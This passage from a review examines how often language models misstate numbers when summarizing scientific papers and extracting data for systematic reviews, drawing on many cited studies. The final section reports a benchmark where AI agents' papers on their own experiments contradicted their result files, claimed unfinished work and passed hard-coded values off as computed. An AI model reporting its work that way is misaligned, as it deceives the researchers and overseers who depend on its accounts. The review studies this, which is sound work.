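Stenzl and colleagues also ran summaries written by people through the same procedure and got a rate of 40.6%, about four times the rate for models. The difference can't be read as a difference in how much people and models invent, because the human summaries covered other papers and were written for the general public. The judges also compared them only with the title and abstract, so explaining a term or taking a correct number from the paper's results section would have raised the rate. Stenzl and colleagues suspect that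 such added context explains much of the difference.

In computer science, *Sci-Surf* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a service that recommends new papers and writes a blog-style digest of each from the full text, figures and tables. Another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, compared 1,000 digests with the papers and sorted the errors into critical ones, which substantially misrepresent the paper, and minor ones, such as imprecise wording.

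| Model and input | Critical errors per digest | Minor errors per digest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text from the web version | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PDF | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Two Qwen models, text from the web version | More than 2 | More than 1.8 |

An average of 0.22 critical errors per digest means that at most 22% of the digests contained one. The same model made about twice as many critical errors when it worked from PDFs, which fits the problems with table layout described earlier. Three people also rated 90 of the digests, and their ratings agreed moderately with DeepSeek-Reasoner's (kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The figures are therefore better for comparing models and inputs than as exact rates.

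Neither study counted numbers separately from other facts. The facts in a cancer abstract include many numbers, but the rate for numbers alone could be higher or lower than the 9.6% rate for all facts.

Models can do much better with specific questions about a complete paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* reports a November 2025 test on 24 papers about a virus that may cause breast cancer. Each model received one whole paper at a time and a long questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no hallucinations in 75 written answers, though its true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The smaller models hallucinated more often.

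### Conclusions broader than the study's

A summary can mislead even if every number in it is right. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models for this and collected 4,900 summaries, of which 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of broad statement:

- a claim about a whole category of people or things, with no indication of how many it applies to
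- a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to do something.

A summary counted as an overgeneralization if it contained such a statement and the original did not. One abstract concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug given weekly at either of two doses, improved blood sugar control in young people over 26 weeks compared with a placebo, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes. That sentence contains no wrong numbers because it omits the doses and the 26 weeks.

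Peters and Chin-Yee also varied the prompt. One version simply asked for a summary, another told the model to work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table below shows what share of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained an overgeneralization, for models that were current in March 2025.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
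| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

These percentages include changes as small as "did not result in" becoming "does not increase", and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording, so they are not rates of false statements. For 100 medical articles, the study also compared the models' summaries with ones experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves.

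Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across the abstracts, it raised the odds of one by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple prompt (95% CI 1.11 to 3.26). The structured prompt for Trial Files worked better, perhaps because it listed the facts to include and gave instructions for missing ones. But the two studies measured different things, and neither tested the other's prompt.

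The odds of a broad conclusion were also 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. But in Roig's test of unanswerable questions, temperature hardly affected how often models made up an answer. Lowering the temperature may therefore do little to reduce invented numbers, even though it makes conclusions more cautious.

Newer models have replaced all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and no one seems to have repeated their test with current models. Related work suggests the tendency persists. According to *Generics in science communication (2026)*, ChatGPT-5 preferred general statements without a quantity for reporting science, while the people surveyed clearly did not.

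Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested more recent models on a harder task, writing research reports that draw on many documents. For each main conclusion in a report, a language model collected evidence for and against it from the documents the report cited. The model then scored the conclusion from 1 (a fair reflection of the evidence) to 5, with 3 or more counting as a material overstatement. On questions from one set of research topics, the share of conclusions that were materially overstated was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

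Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summaries because it stayed closest to the original. In the newer test, both GPT models overstated less than both Claude models, so a ranking from one model generation and task is a poor guide to the next. The percentages are rough, because a human annotator agreed with the judge in only 62% of the cases where the judge scored a conclusion 3 or more.

Some of the overstatement came from the models not reading their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on excerpts from the search tool. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, or both. Each measure helped somewhat on its own, and using both cut the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for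 Sonnet 5.

### Numbers in deep-research reports

Tools that search the web and write a long report can make mistakes in choosing sources as well as in summarizing them. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) tested two such tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high. In August 2025 they asked each to propose updates to a German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. They compared every trial result in the two drafts, such as a hazard ratio or a median survival time, with the original publication. A result counted as correct only if both the number and its clinical context matched.

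Gemini got 20 of 23 results right (87%, exact 95% interval 66% to 97%), and o4-mini-high got 16 of 26 right (62%, exact 95% interval 41% to 80%). o4-mini-high made most of its errors in the second half of its draft, where it got 5 of 13 results right, compared with 11 of 13 in the first half. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in long summaries by smaller models. The o4-mini-high draft also described 12 studies that do not exist.

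The results cover one guideline and one draft per model, and both models are now out of date. The share of wrong results also includes both invented numbers and real ones from a different trial. Some of the errors may come from the sources, since about a fifth of those each model cited were news reports.

Tests of newer tools mostly score claims or citations as a whole, without reporting errors in numbers separately. *DeepFact (2026)*, a paper on the accuracy of deep-research reports, does list misreported counts, percentages, means and confidence intervals as a separate type of error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted numbers, but in papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments rather than in summaries of existing papers.

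There seems to be no published count of wrong numbers in paper summaries written by the models in use in December 2026. There also seems to be no published rate, for any model, of invented confidence intervals or of summaries with a table that is not in the paper. The closest evidence on intervals is the statistical integrity score for Williams's 51 summaries, which combines them with other statistical claims. None of these studies reports separate results for papers that leave out a value the summary is supposed to include, although models seem most likely to invent a value in that case.

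## How often numbers are wrong when models extract study data into tables

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and often combines their results into one estimate through meta-analysis. To do this, reviewers copy the same kinds of facts from every paper into a table, which they call data extraction. Gartlehner (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes two common safeguards against mistakes: two people fill in the table independently, or one person fills it in and another checks it.

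Error rates are easier to measure in data extraction than in summaries because each table cell calls for a particular fact. A checker can count blank cells as well as wrong ones, and can compare models on the same cells. A table that people have already filled in can serve as the reference standard, although it may contain mistakes too.

### Models and people in six ongoing reviews

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of extracting 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six ongoing systematic reviews. A version of Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person checked its work, while reviewers extracted the same data in parallel without a model. Adjudicators then assessed both sets of entries without knowing which method had produced them.

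| Measure | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items with an error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Required items found (sensitivity) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Extracted items that were right (positive predictive value) | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Missed items were the most common error with both methods. Fewer than 1% of the items that Claude and its human checker extracted were wrong, and this approach saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The table doesn't show how well Claude would have done alone, because a person had already corrected its work.

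The two methods agreed on 77.2% of the items and disagreed on 22.8%. Their error rates were 9.0% and 11.0%, so errors could explain disagreement on at most 20.0% of items, even if the methods never erred on the same one. For at least 2.8% of items, the adjudicators accepted two different answers.

### More blanks than inventions

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested models without human correction. In mid-2024 they gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the PDFs of 36 studies used in a Japanese sepsis guideline. Each model filled in 504 cells with background information, such as study design and participants, and 208 cells with outcomes, such as deaths. The researchers repeated the procedure twice.

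Claude 3 Sonnet extracted outcomes most accurately, with errors in an average of 19.3% of cells. ChatGPT-4o made errors in 35.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 72.2%. The following table sorts the outcome errors from the first session.

| Model | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 62 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

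"Incorrect" includes values that the model took from the wrong group, outcome or time point, so it is close to what earlier sections call misattributed numbers. Each model fabricated at most two of its 208 outcome entries, or about 1%. Of the 504 background entries, ChatGPT-4o fabricated two, Claude one and Gemini eleven.

Oami and colleagues report fabrications as a share of errors, which makes them look more common than they are. Across the three sessions, fabrications made up 10.0% of Claude's outcome errors. About a fifth of the cells had an error, so roughly 2% of the cells contained a fabrication.

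Helms Andersen and colleagues found somewhat more fabrication. They had Elicit and GPT-4o each extract the population, the study design and a review-specific variable from 30 articles, which came from three reviews. They found confabulations in seven of the 180 extractions (3.9%). Five of the seven included a value that appears nowhere in the article, one was a real value with the wrong label, and one was a calculation with the wrong inputs. An extraction can hold several numbers, so the share of individual numbers that the tools invented was probably lower than 3.9%.

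A less accurate system tested by the UK Health Security Agency had a similarly low rate of fabrication. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, used Llama 3 70B with a search step that selected passages from each article. The model hallucinated in two of 173 fields (1.2%) but made major errors in 37 (21%). These errors misrepresented the article, for example by listing interventions that the study had not evaluated.

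Blanks are easier to deal with than invented numbers because a reviewer can see them and look up the values. But a reviewer may also assume that a blank means the paper didn't report the result. If unfavorable results tend to appear in tables that the model can't read, the blanks will bias the review even if every extracted number is correct.

### Study descriptions and outcomes

Models are much better at describing a study than at extracting its results. In the sepsis test, Claude 3 Sonnet had no error in 92.4% of background cells and 80.7% of outcome cells, compared with 90.2% and 27.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Helms Andersen and colleagues found the same pattern. The two tools got everything right in 59 of 60 extractions of study design but in only 43 of 60 for the review-specific variable, which also accounted for six of the seven confabulations.

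Part of the gap in the sepsis test comes from the scoring. A background cell counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was right, but an outcome cell needed exactly the right numbers. The outcome entries also varied more between sessions. Claude gave the same entry in all three sessions for 65.6% of the outcome cells, and ChatGPT-4o did so for 44.8%.

Simmons and colleagues rated an extraction acceptable if it was correct or contained only errors that a competent reviewer might make. They give results for each data field, and those below each cover 21 to 24 studies of measures against COVID-19.

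| Field | Accurate | Major error | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 79% | 4% | 92% |
| Study design | 71% | 0% | 90% |
| Time period | 29% | 17% | 54% |
| Participants or population | 24% | 29% | 67% |
| Outcomes | 4% | 42% | 50% |

The wording of the prompts explains some of the weak results. The reference table gave dates for the time period, but the model was asked how long the study lasted, with "10 weeks" as an example. The model was also asked what outcomes the study had monitored, while the human reviewers had recorded only those relevant to their review. A model that correctly listed every outcome could therefore be marked as making a major error. The outcomes field covered only which outcomes a study measured, so it doesn't test how well the model would have copied the results.

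None of these studies reports a separate error rate for standard deviations, which show how widely individual measurements vary. Reviewers often need standard deviations to pool averages, but papers often print the standard error instead, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For a group of 120 people, the standard error is about 11 times smaller. If a model records it as the standard deviation, the study looks far more precise than it was. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a model extracts a correct effect size but ties it to the wrong variables.

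### Newer models and missing values

More recent models had much lower error rates on a narrow task. In *End-to-End Reliability of Automated Systems for Diagnostic Evidence Extraction*, Kravchuk, Rodas Garzaro and colleagues used eight papers about two urine tests for bladder cancer, Uromonitor and cytology (the examination of cells under a microscope). For each test in each paper, a system had to extract the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

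The papers did not give enough information to determine five of the 16 sets of counts. The systems were prompted to use only absolute numbers stated explicitly in the paper, and to answer "Not derivable" if any of the four counts was uncertain. Each system went through the papers 20 times, making 320 attempts in total.

| System | All four counts right, of 220 | Correctly declined, of 100 | Right overall |
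|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 214 | 99 | 97.8% |
| MedNuggetizer, a specialized tool | 213 | 100 | 97.8% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 208 | 100 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 201 | 100 | 94.1% |

The 97.8% includes the attempts in which Claude correctly gave no numbers. When the paper did report the counts, Claude got all four right in 97.3% of attempts.

Models seem most likely to invent a value when a count is missing, but the four systems did so only once in 400 attempts. Those attempts repeated the same five cases from three papers, so they are weak evidence of how often the systems would invent counts for other papers. The prompt also gave the systems an explicit way to decline.

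Kravchuk and colleagues then tried a looser prompt that let the three general-purpose models reconstruct counts from percentages under specified rules. Over three runs, the models got every available set of counts right. They reconstructed counts in 22 of 36 attempts at four sets that the researchers considered ambiguous. Claude's reconstructions were inconsistent at least once for two of these four sets, and Gemini's for three. All three models still declined every time for the one set whose data were entirely absent.

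Even a rare error can matter in a table this small. In three attempts, Claude got three of the four counts wrong for one Uromonitor study, which changed the test's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects, by as much as 10.6 percentage points. Each of the other systems made an error in a cytology table that changed the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, by 25 percentage points. Claude's other three failures on counts that were in the paper changed none of these measures, probably because Claude had declined to give the numbers.

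Larger tables are harder to fill accurately. *EviSearch* (2026) tested extraction from randomized prostate cancer trials, with 133 columns to fill for each. Another model, Claude Opus 5, scored every cell for correctness and completeness. A single pass over the paper scored 89.0%. EviSearch, which compares the work of two extraction agents, scored 91.7%, slightly less than the 92.3% one of those agents scored alone. After a review step covered 15.6% of the cells, the score rose to 95.2%.

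EviSearch also records a page and a quotation for each value, and a second reading of the page reproduced 98.9% of the values. If the second reading was reliable, few of the remaining errors can be invented numbers. Most would be omissions, incomplete entries or real values entered for the wrong question.

Both tests asked for facts from clinical papers, but newer models still have trouble with fields that require judgment. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compared model output with human tables for 536 papers. In fields that allowed several choices, GPT-5 matched the human entry in 66.0% of cases, up from 58.3% for GPT-4.1. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, a conference review of studies published since January 2025, found accuracies from 37.0% to 66.7% in regulatory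 and clinical trial tasks. Developers have since released successors to GPT-5 and to the three general-purpose models in the bladder cancer test.

### When the human table is wrong

All these error rates depend on a human reference that may itself be wrong. If people made a mistake in 4% of the cells, a model that filled in every cell correctly would score only 96%. A model could also score too high by making the same mistakes as the people who compiled the reference.

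Three of the studies measured errors by people as well as by models.

| Study | What counts as one unit | Human error rate | Model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | One item | 11.0% | 9.0%, after a human check |
| Long and colleagues | One answer to a question | 4.37% | 1.51% |
| Kravchuk and colleagues | One set of four counts | 37.5% | 2.2% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, separated errors from differences of interpretation. They used a published review of AI in medical education, for which people had answered 17 questions about each of 187 papers. GPT-4o answered the same questions, and its answers differed from the human ones in 769 of 3,179 cases (24.2%). Long and colleagues checked both sets of answers against the papers and found that GPT-4o's were inaccurate in 1.51% of all cases and the human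 ones in 4.37%. In the other differing cases (18.3% of the total), both answers were defensible, or they differed in detail or fell into neighboring categories.

The result favors the model for several reasons. Long and colleagues refined the prompts until agreement with the human table stopped improving, and they used another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, to check the answers against the papers. They looked for errors only where the answers differed, so they would have missed any mistake that GPT-4o shared with the human reviewers. The questions were about things like a paper's aims, country and use of AI, and few required a number, so the 1.51% is not an error rate for sample sizes or effect sizes.

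The bladder cancer test shows how unreliable a single human extractor can be. Four clinicians, working alone, each extracted 16 sets of counts, and together they got 40 of the 64 right. The most accurate got 14 right but took 145 minutes. The other three took between 28 and 42 minutes and got between eight and ten right. For two sets, none of the clinicians found the correct counts, although the four systems almost always did. Kravchuk and colleagues compared the models with a benchmark that people had adjudicated. If they had used one clinician's table instead, many correct answers from the models would have counted as errors.

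In the sepsis test, when Oami and colleagues noticed a mistake in the human-extracted data, they checked the articles and corrected the reference data. This kept many correct model entries from being counted as errors, but identifying errors still required some judgment. The two people who assessed ChatGPT-4o's outcome entries agreed on whether an entry contained an error in only 75.8% of cases, before a third reviewer settled the disagreements.

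Human mistakes weaken claims that a model extracts data less accurately than people, but they don't explain the large gaps. Error rates for outcomes ranged from 19% to 72% across Claude 3 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though all three were checked against the same corrected reference.

According to Elicit, a randomized noninferiority trial, available as a preprint, found that its tool had a hallucination rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points, the same as experienced human reviewers. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than an established one by more than a margin chosen in advance. With a human rate of 1.0%, a margin of two percentage points would let a tool pass with almost three times as many hallucinations.

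Elicit's announcement gives no margin and no definition of a hallucination. It also doesn't name the people who ran the trial, so it is unclear whether anyone independent of the company was involved. The rate is plausible, since most of the other studies also found invented content in only a few percent of cells or fewer. But a tool with a low hallucination rate can still omit a lot. Elicit separately reports 96% accuracy for methods, participants and interventions, a list that does not include results.

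### From one wrong cell to a wrong pooled estimate

A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise studies. In the simplest method, the weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. The imaginary trial from the first section had a risk ratio of 0.60 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 1.02. Its standard error on the logarithmic scale was 0.269, so its weight is 1/0.269² ≈ 13.8. Suppose a model enters the invented interval of 0.42 to 0.86 instead. The standard error that follows from that interval is

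(ln 0.86 − ln 0.42) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.183,

and the weight rises to 29.9.

Suppose a reviewer pools this trial with a second one that found no difference (risk ratio 1.00, 95% CI 0.68 to 1.48) and has a weight of 25. To get the pooled result, the reviewer takes the weighted average of the two log risk ratios and converts it back to a risk ratio.

| Interval entered for the first trial | Pooled risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
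|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.35 to 1.02) | 0.83 | 0.61 to 1.14 |
| Invented (0.42 to 0.86) | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.99 |

The invented interval turns an inconclusive meta-analysis into a statistically significant one, even though both effect sizes are correct.

In a real meta-analysis with many studies, errors may partly cancel out. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having six open-weight models repeat the data extraction for a 2015 meta-analysis of intercropping (growing two crops in the same field). The original researchers had compiled 746 records by hand from 100 papers, 90 of which Lu and colleagues could match to the human data.

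Each record compares a mixture with the same two crops grown separately. The main outcome is the land-equivalent ratio, which adds up each crop's yield in the mixture as a fraction of its yield alone. If barley produces 60% of its usual yield per hectare and peas produce 50%, the ratio is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Growing the same amounts separately would take 10% more land. The meta-analysis asked whether the ratio is higher when the two growing periods overlap less. It measured this with an index that runs from 0, for complete overlap, to 1, for none:

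index = 1 − (time both crops are growing) / (time from first sowing to last harvest).

Lu and colleagues tried a single prompt, a two-step workflow and a team of agents to extract records with 42 fields each. The information for one record may be spread over the text, several tables and their footnotes. The single prompt generally worked best, and its highest mean score was 0.577 out of 1. The extra steps in the other two methods gave the systems more chances to lose context or pass on mistakes.

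#### How the score treats values that curators left out

The score combines three measures. Similarity (S) is how well the values agree where both the model and the human table have one. The factual rate (F) is the share of the model's filled fields for which the human table also has a value. Completeness (C) is the share of filled fields in the human table for which the model also has one. The combined score is

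E = 2SFC / (SF + C).

Lu and colleagues count a hallucination when the model fills in a field that is empty in the human table, and F measures how rarely this happens. F doesn't depend on whether the value is in the paper, so a correctly copied planting density counts as a hallucination if the curators left that field blank. An invented yield doesn't count as one if the curators recorded any yield for that comparison, but it lowers S.

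The same problem affects whole records. Curators record only the comparisons they find useful for their question, and a paper may contain others. When a model returns more records than the human table has, every filled field in the surplus records counts as a hallucination. For one paper in a sample of eight, the team of agents produced 15 records, while the human table had two. Some of the extra 13 may be real comparisons that the curators left out, and others may be duplicates or wrong combinations. *SciLitBench* (2026), a test of literature reviews by models, separately judges whether each extra item is correct and has support in the paper.

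A different definition of hallucination would not raise the scores much. For example, a model with S = 0.7, F = 0.8 and C = 0.6 would score about 0.58. If every supposed hallucination were a real value, F would rise to 1, but the score would rise only to about 0.65. Technical failures also lowered some scores. The smallest model, Qwen3.6-27B, returned a usable table for only 48 of the 90 papers with the single prompt. Lu and colleagues counted a missing table as a set of omissions if another method had produced one for that paper.

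#### The direction survives, the size does not

Lu and colleagues then ran the original statistical analysis on the extracted data. With the data extracted by people from the 90 papers, the slope was 0.290 (95% CI 0.166 to 0.413), meaning the land-equivalent ratio rises by 0.29 between complete overlap and none. With the single prompt, all six models gave positive slopes, five of them statistically significant, but most were too large. The closest, 0.295, came from Qwen3.6-27B, but its confidence interval included zero.

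Random copying errors are unlikely to be the main reason for the large slopes. Random errors in the overlap index would normally flatten the slope, by a factor of

(true variance) / (true variance + error variance),

and random errors in the land-equivalent ratio would mostly widen the confidence interval. Slopes that are too steep point instead to systematic errors or to gaps in the data. The analysis could use a record only if the model had supplied enough information for both measures, so papers with hard-to-read tables or missing dates may have dropped out.

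The choice of papers makes a large difference even without extraction errors. With human data, the slope was about 0.211 for all 100 papers and 0.290 without the ten that Lu and colleagues could not match.

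## Real numbers attached to the wrong result

Researchers who study data extraction write a finding as a tuple, an ordered list with one slot each for the population, the two variables being related, the statistical method, the sample size and the estimated effect. For the imaginary heart attack trial, the tuple might be (patients in the trial, treatment against control, heart attack, risk ratio, 240, 0.60). Binding means putting the right values together in one tuple. A model can copy all the numbers correctly and still bind them wrongly, as in the example summary, which attributed the control group's 30 events to the treatment group.

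Real trials leave more room for such mistakes because they often report the same outcome several times. SELECT2 tested a procedure that removes the clot from a blocked artery in people with large strokes. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, had automated systems extract the number of deaths within 90 days from the trial. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, returned 42 deaths among 178 patients who had the procedure and 44 among 174 who did not. Those are the trial's counts of deaths in the hospital. The 90-day counts were 68 of 177 and 71 of 171.

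The risk ratio is about 0.93 with either set of counts, so a reader who looked only at the effect size would not notice the error. But the wrong counts put mortality after the procedure at 24% instead of 38%, and would give the trial about half its proper weight in a simple meta-analysis.

Besides the time point, a model can get the comparison, population, outcome or type of analysis wrong. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes an automated review system and lists its known failures, which include reading from the wrong table and confusing results for everyone assigned to a treatment with results for only those patients who followed the study protocol.

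A binding error can also reverse a result. The IPSOS trial compared the cancer drug atezolizumab with chemotherapy. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in a table of the trial's results in one pass and got only 55.6% of the cells on overall survival right. In two subgroups, it swapped the median survival times of the two treatments. In one subgroup, the times were 10.2 and 8.4 months, so the treatment with the shorter survival appeared to have the longer one.

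The same model got the whole table right when it worked inside a system that rereads the paper and corrects the table's entries, so the values were readable. Ren and colleagues chose this trial to illustrate how a single pass can fail, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur in general.

### From single facts to whole findings

In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza measured how accuracy changes as a model has to link more pieces of information. They used 52 papers from civil engineering, medicine, agriculture, earth and environmental science, and social science. The medical papers, for example, related children's body measurements to nearsightedness. An expert had recorded every association in the papers by hand, including 1,147 effect sizes.

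GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, a large open-weight model, then answered queries that ranged from a single property to a whole finding. An answer counted as correct only if every part matched the expert's record and came from the right paper. The scores below are averages over both models, all five fields and two ways of supplying the papers.

| What the model had to extract | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
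| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Population | 0.35 |
| Independent variables (predictors) | 0.37 |
| Dependent variables (outcomes) | 0.42 |
| Pairs of predictor and outcome | 0.26 |
| Pairs with their statistical method | 0.21 |
| Pairs with method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

Sample sizes were among the easiest facts to find, but scores fell when a model also had to match a sample size to its population. Queries that joined the population to its sample size, its country or both averaged only 0.24.

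Some decline is unavoidable, because each extra part is another chance to make a mistake. If a model found the right predictor 37% of the time and the right outcome 42% of the time, and the two were unrelated, it would get both right about 16% of the time. The models did better than that, scoring 0.26 on pairs. The comparison is rough because an F1 score isn't a probability, but it means that the falling scores alone don't prove a problem with binding, and that the wrong answers are better evidence of one.

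In the queries about pairs, 688 of 4,430 wrong answers (15.5%) named the right two variables but reversed their roles. The harm of this error depends on the statistic. A correlation, such as one between body weight and nearsightedness, keeps the same value when the roles are reversed. The slope of a regression line generally changes, because it is the difference in the outcome for each unit of the predictor.

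A second type of error, which Tan and D'Souza call binding drift, joins parts of different analyses in the same paper. A paper may report an association before and after adjusting for age, and a model may present the unadjusted effect size as the adjusted one. When the models read one paper at a time, 518 of 2,403 wrong answers to the two most complex queries (21.6%) combined a real pair of variables with a method, effect size or condition from elsewhere.

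Models also returned only some of the results in long lists. In the most complex query, recall averaged 0.45 for papers with one to five findings and 0.32 for papers with 31 or more. These figures are hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.00 for the same query, which means that practically no answer matched. Tan and D'Souza don't explain the discrepancy. The decline in recall is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

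Supplying all of a field's papers at once hurt Qwen3-VL much more than GPT-5.2. Qwen's overall score fell from 0.35 to 0.18, and its score for binding variables to their units, methods and effects fell from 0.22 to 0.05. GPT-5.2's overall score fell only from 0.28 to 0.24, and its score for finding single facts about a study, such as its country, rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

Small mistakes had large effects when a question required a calculation over several papers. When asked how many studies in a field had a sample size above 100, the models gave the right count in only 20% of cases, although their F1 score for the sample sizes was 0.66. One missing or wrong sample size can change the count.

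One person annotated the papers, and a language model decided borderline matches, so the exact scores deserve some caution. The zero for whole findings is also not a general limit on what models can do. Xie and colleagues asked for complete results, such as the number of events and the size of each group, and specified the comparison, outcome and time point. A system therefore had to find one result instead of listing every association in a paper. Their own system had an F1 of 86.29%, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, had 84.62%. This suggests that a model is far better at matching numbers to the right result when someone asks for one precisely described result than when they ask for all of a paper's findings.

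### Why models mix up neighboring values

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined how models retrieve one item of a bound pair. Suppose the input is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model can find the answer in three ways:

- by position: pie is in the second pair, so the answer is the name in the second pair
- by the word in the question: the answer is the name that goes with "pie"
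- by a direct pointer to "Ann" that the model has already worked out.

To tell the three methods apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two versions of the text in which each method would lead to a different answer. They copied some of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and recorded which answer it gave. When the text contained 20 groups of items, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from nearby groups. The models relied more on the other two methods in the middle.

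A results table is also a long list of bound items, so imprecise tracking of position could explain why a model sometimes takes a value from the next row. This is only an analogy, since the experiments used simple made-up sentences. They also tested older Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested a case closer to a trial that reports an outcome at several time points. They gave models a sequence that assigned each of 46 categories several values in turn. For example, "visual art" might first be impressionism and later baroque. The models then had to name either the first or the latest value.

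| Type of wrong answer | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from nowhere in the input | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Other | 2.4% | 1.4% |

When the models gave a wrong value, it was nearly always a real one from another point in the sequence. But the right answer was always in the input, so the test doesn't cover papers that leave out a value.

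Binding errors also add up quickly. If a model attaches each value to the right result 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 50 values in a table right 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per value, that falls to 8%.

*Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in the Qwen2.5 models. As the input grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the largest model's accuracy in finding a single value fell gradually from 96% to 63%. When requests needed several values at once, accuracy dropped from above 90% to zero between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) also reports that recall collapses once a model must track too many bindings.

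### Papers that agents write about their own experiments

The most detailed count of misattributed numbers comes from papers in which AI agents report their own experiments, not from summaries of other people's work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the numbers in these papers with the agents' result files.

The papers come from a benchmark that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own work in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents received the original papers with their code and data, and each attempted all 15 studies, producing 135 papers in total. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, judged every paper four times.

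None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 85 papers the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, in 90 the description didn't match the code, and in 68 the text reported work that the agent had not completed. A paper could have more than one of these faults. Only two presented values typed into the code as computed results. The number of papers with contradicted numbers ranged from none of 15 for GPT-6 Astra to 14 of 15 for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

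GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 re-judge 30 of the papers, 12 passed the integrity check, compared with six under the original judge. The second judge ranked the groups of agents in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the pass rate.

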